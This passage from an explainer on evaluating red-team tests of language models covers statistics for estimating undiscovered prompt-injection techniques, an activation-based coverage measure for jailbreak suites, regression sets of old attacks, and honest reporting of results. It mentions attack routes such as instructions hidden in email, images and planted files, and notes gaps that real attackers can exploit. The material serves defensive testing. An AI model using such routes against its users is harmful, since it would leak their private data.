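### How many techniques are still missing?

Successful attacks contain information about the ones that testers haven't found. Suppose a red team collects 200 successes, sorts them into 25 techniques, and finds that 10 of the techniques occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next success will use a technique missing from the collection:

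chance of an unseen technique ≈ techniques seen once / all successes = 10/200 = 5%

This works because each of the 200 successes in the collection can be treated as if it had just arrived. Its technique would be new if none of the other 199 used it, which is true for 10 of the 200, or 5%.

The estimate is rough, since seeing 5 or 15 techniques once instead of 10 would change it to 2.5% or 7.5%. It also depends heavily on how the team sorts attacks into techniques. It approaches 100% if the team treats every change of wording as a new technique, because almost every technique then occurs only once, and it is zero if the team calls everything "prompt injection".

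Red-teamers often reuse a trick that works, which makes the estimate of how many future successes will use a new technique too low, because the repeats add successes without adding techniques. The 2025 prompt injection competition produced 8,648 successes, and its organizers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. At most 27 strategies could have occurred only once, so the estimate would be at most 27 divided by 8,648, or about 0.3%. It would be unwise to conclude from this that only one in 300 future successes will use a new technique. Counting each technique once per contestant would give a fairer estimate.

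Both calculations treat the next attack as another random draw from the same source. If all 300 failed attacks were instructions in the text of an email, the 1% limit applies only to attacks of that kind. The Good–Turing estimate can allow for techniques that the red team missed, but only those it could have found by continuing in the same way. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, in which a program loads a planted file, could not have appeared in a test made up of injected instructions, and a real attacker can look for such gaps.

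### Can a model's internals reveal what a test has missed?

Software testers often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that their tests run. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose a similar measure for jailbreak tests. They run 100 known harmful prompts through a model, record the activations in its middle layers, and extract the 64 main directions in which these activations vary. Some directions have a recognizable meaning. In one model, the prompts that scored highest on one direction were about weapons, and those that scored highest on another were about self-harm.

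Six measures then count how much of this space a test suite reaches:

- the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly
- the share of directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt
- how much of each direction's range, from weak to strong, the prompts cover
- the share of 32 clusters of related prompts that the suite reaches
- the share of pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together
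- the share of clusters with at least one test prompt far from the center

Harmless filler has little effect on the six measures. When Wei and colleagues added successful jailbreaks to one collection of harmful prompts, the average of the six measures rose by 17.9%, while adding harmless prompts raised it by only 2.7%. Adding the harmless prompts raised older measures that count active neurons by 43.3%.

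That makes RACC useful for removing repetitive items from a suite, but there is much less reason to think that high coverage predicts new failures. In the most relevant experiment, Wei and colleagues used the measures to rank batches of attack attempts, 70% of which had failed. The top half of the batches contained an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks when ranked by versions of RACC, compared with 89 when ranked by the neuron measures. However, the attacks already existed, and they came from the same benchmark as the 100 calibration prompts. A real test of prediction would score several suites and check later whether the ones with higher coverage had revealed more of the weaknesses that attackers went on to exploit.

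One result suggests that RACC might do badly on that test. A suite containing only categories of harm absent from the 100 prompts had 25% lower coverage than an equally large suite on familiar categories. A team that tried to maximize coverage would therefore tend to favor harms it already knew about. The measures can also give high scores to the wrong prompts. The prompt that added most to the count of pairs was a reasonable question: "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?"

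Wei and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their method requires reading a model's activations, so outsiders without that access can't use it. It also doesn't measure coverage of routes, so a suite could reach full coverage without including any attachments. For an agent, it may be more informative to count the pairs of inputs and powers in the threat model and report how many the team has tested.

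### What to do with old attacks

The developer should keep old attacks in a regression set and run it after every change, because an attack that has failed for a year can start to work again on a new model. An attack should move from the main test to the regression set when the developer has trained on it, when it becomes public, or when it has stopped working on every current model.

CAISI found that attacks which beat robust models also tend to work on weaker ones, so these attacks are the most valuable to keep if the company might switch to a cheaper model.

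A test should report results for old and new attacks separately. Suppose 900 old attacks all fail and 10 of 100 new ones succeed. The combined success rate is 1%, far below the 10% rate for new attacks, and adding more old attacks that fail would lower it further. The regression set of old attacks hardly needs a percentage, because every attack in it should fail and any success is a fault to fix before release.

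### Reporting the result

When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The headline was based on a test of 129 browser scenarios, in which no attack succeeded in ten attempts per scenario with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. This is a very good result, but it is far from showing that the problem is solved. By the same arithmetic as above, it supports an upper limit of about 2.3% on the share of such scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts.

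For the email assistant, a responsible statement might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> The company froze the assistant on March 1 and tested it until May 31 against instructions hidden in incoming email, including attached images. An attack succeeded if private mail reached an address the user had not chosen. The company drew 300 attacks at random from those first seen after March 1 and tried each one once. None succeeded, so the success rate for attacks from this source is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. An attacker who knew the defense made 200 attempts in each of 60 scenarios, and six of the 12,000 attempts succeeded, in two scenarios. The true share of scenarios in which such an attacker would succeed could be as high as 10%, so the test does not show that the company met its 5% target. A filter trained without examples of encoded instructions missed 12% of them, and one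 trained without attached images missed 55% of the attacks in images. The assistant refused 9 of 3,000 ordinary harmless requests. Two of 1,500 retired attacks worked again, and the company has fixed both faults. It did not test web pages, stored memory or files that a program might load.

An overclaiming statement could use the same data:

> In tests with 13,800 attacks, the assistant blocked more than 99.9%. It protects users against prompt injection, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

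The percentage is correct, since only 8 of the 13,800 attempts succeeded. But most of those were repeated attempts by one attacker, who still got through in two scenarios, and another 1,500 were old attacks that the company had already trained against. No evidence supports the second sentence for web pages, stored memory or planted files, and the 55% miss rate for images is a good reason to doubt it.
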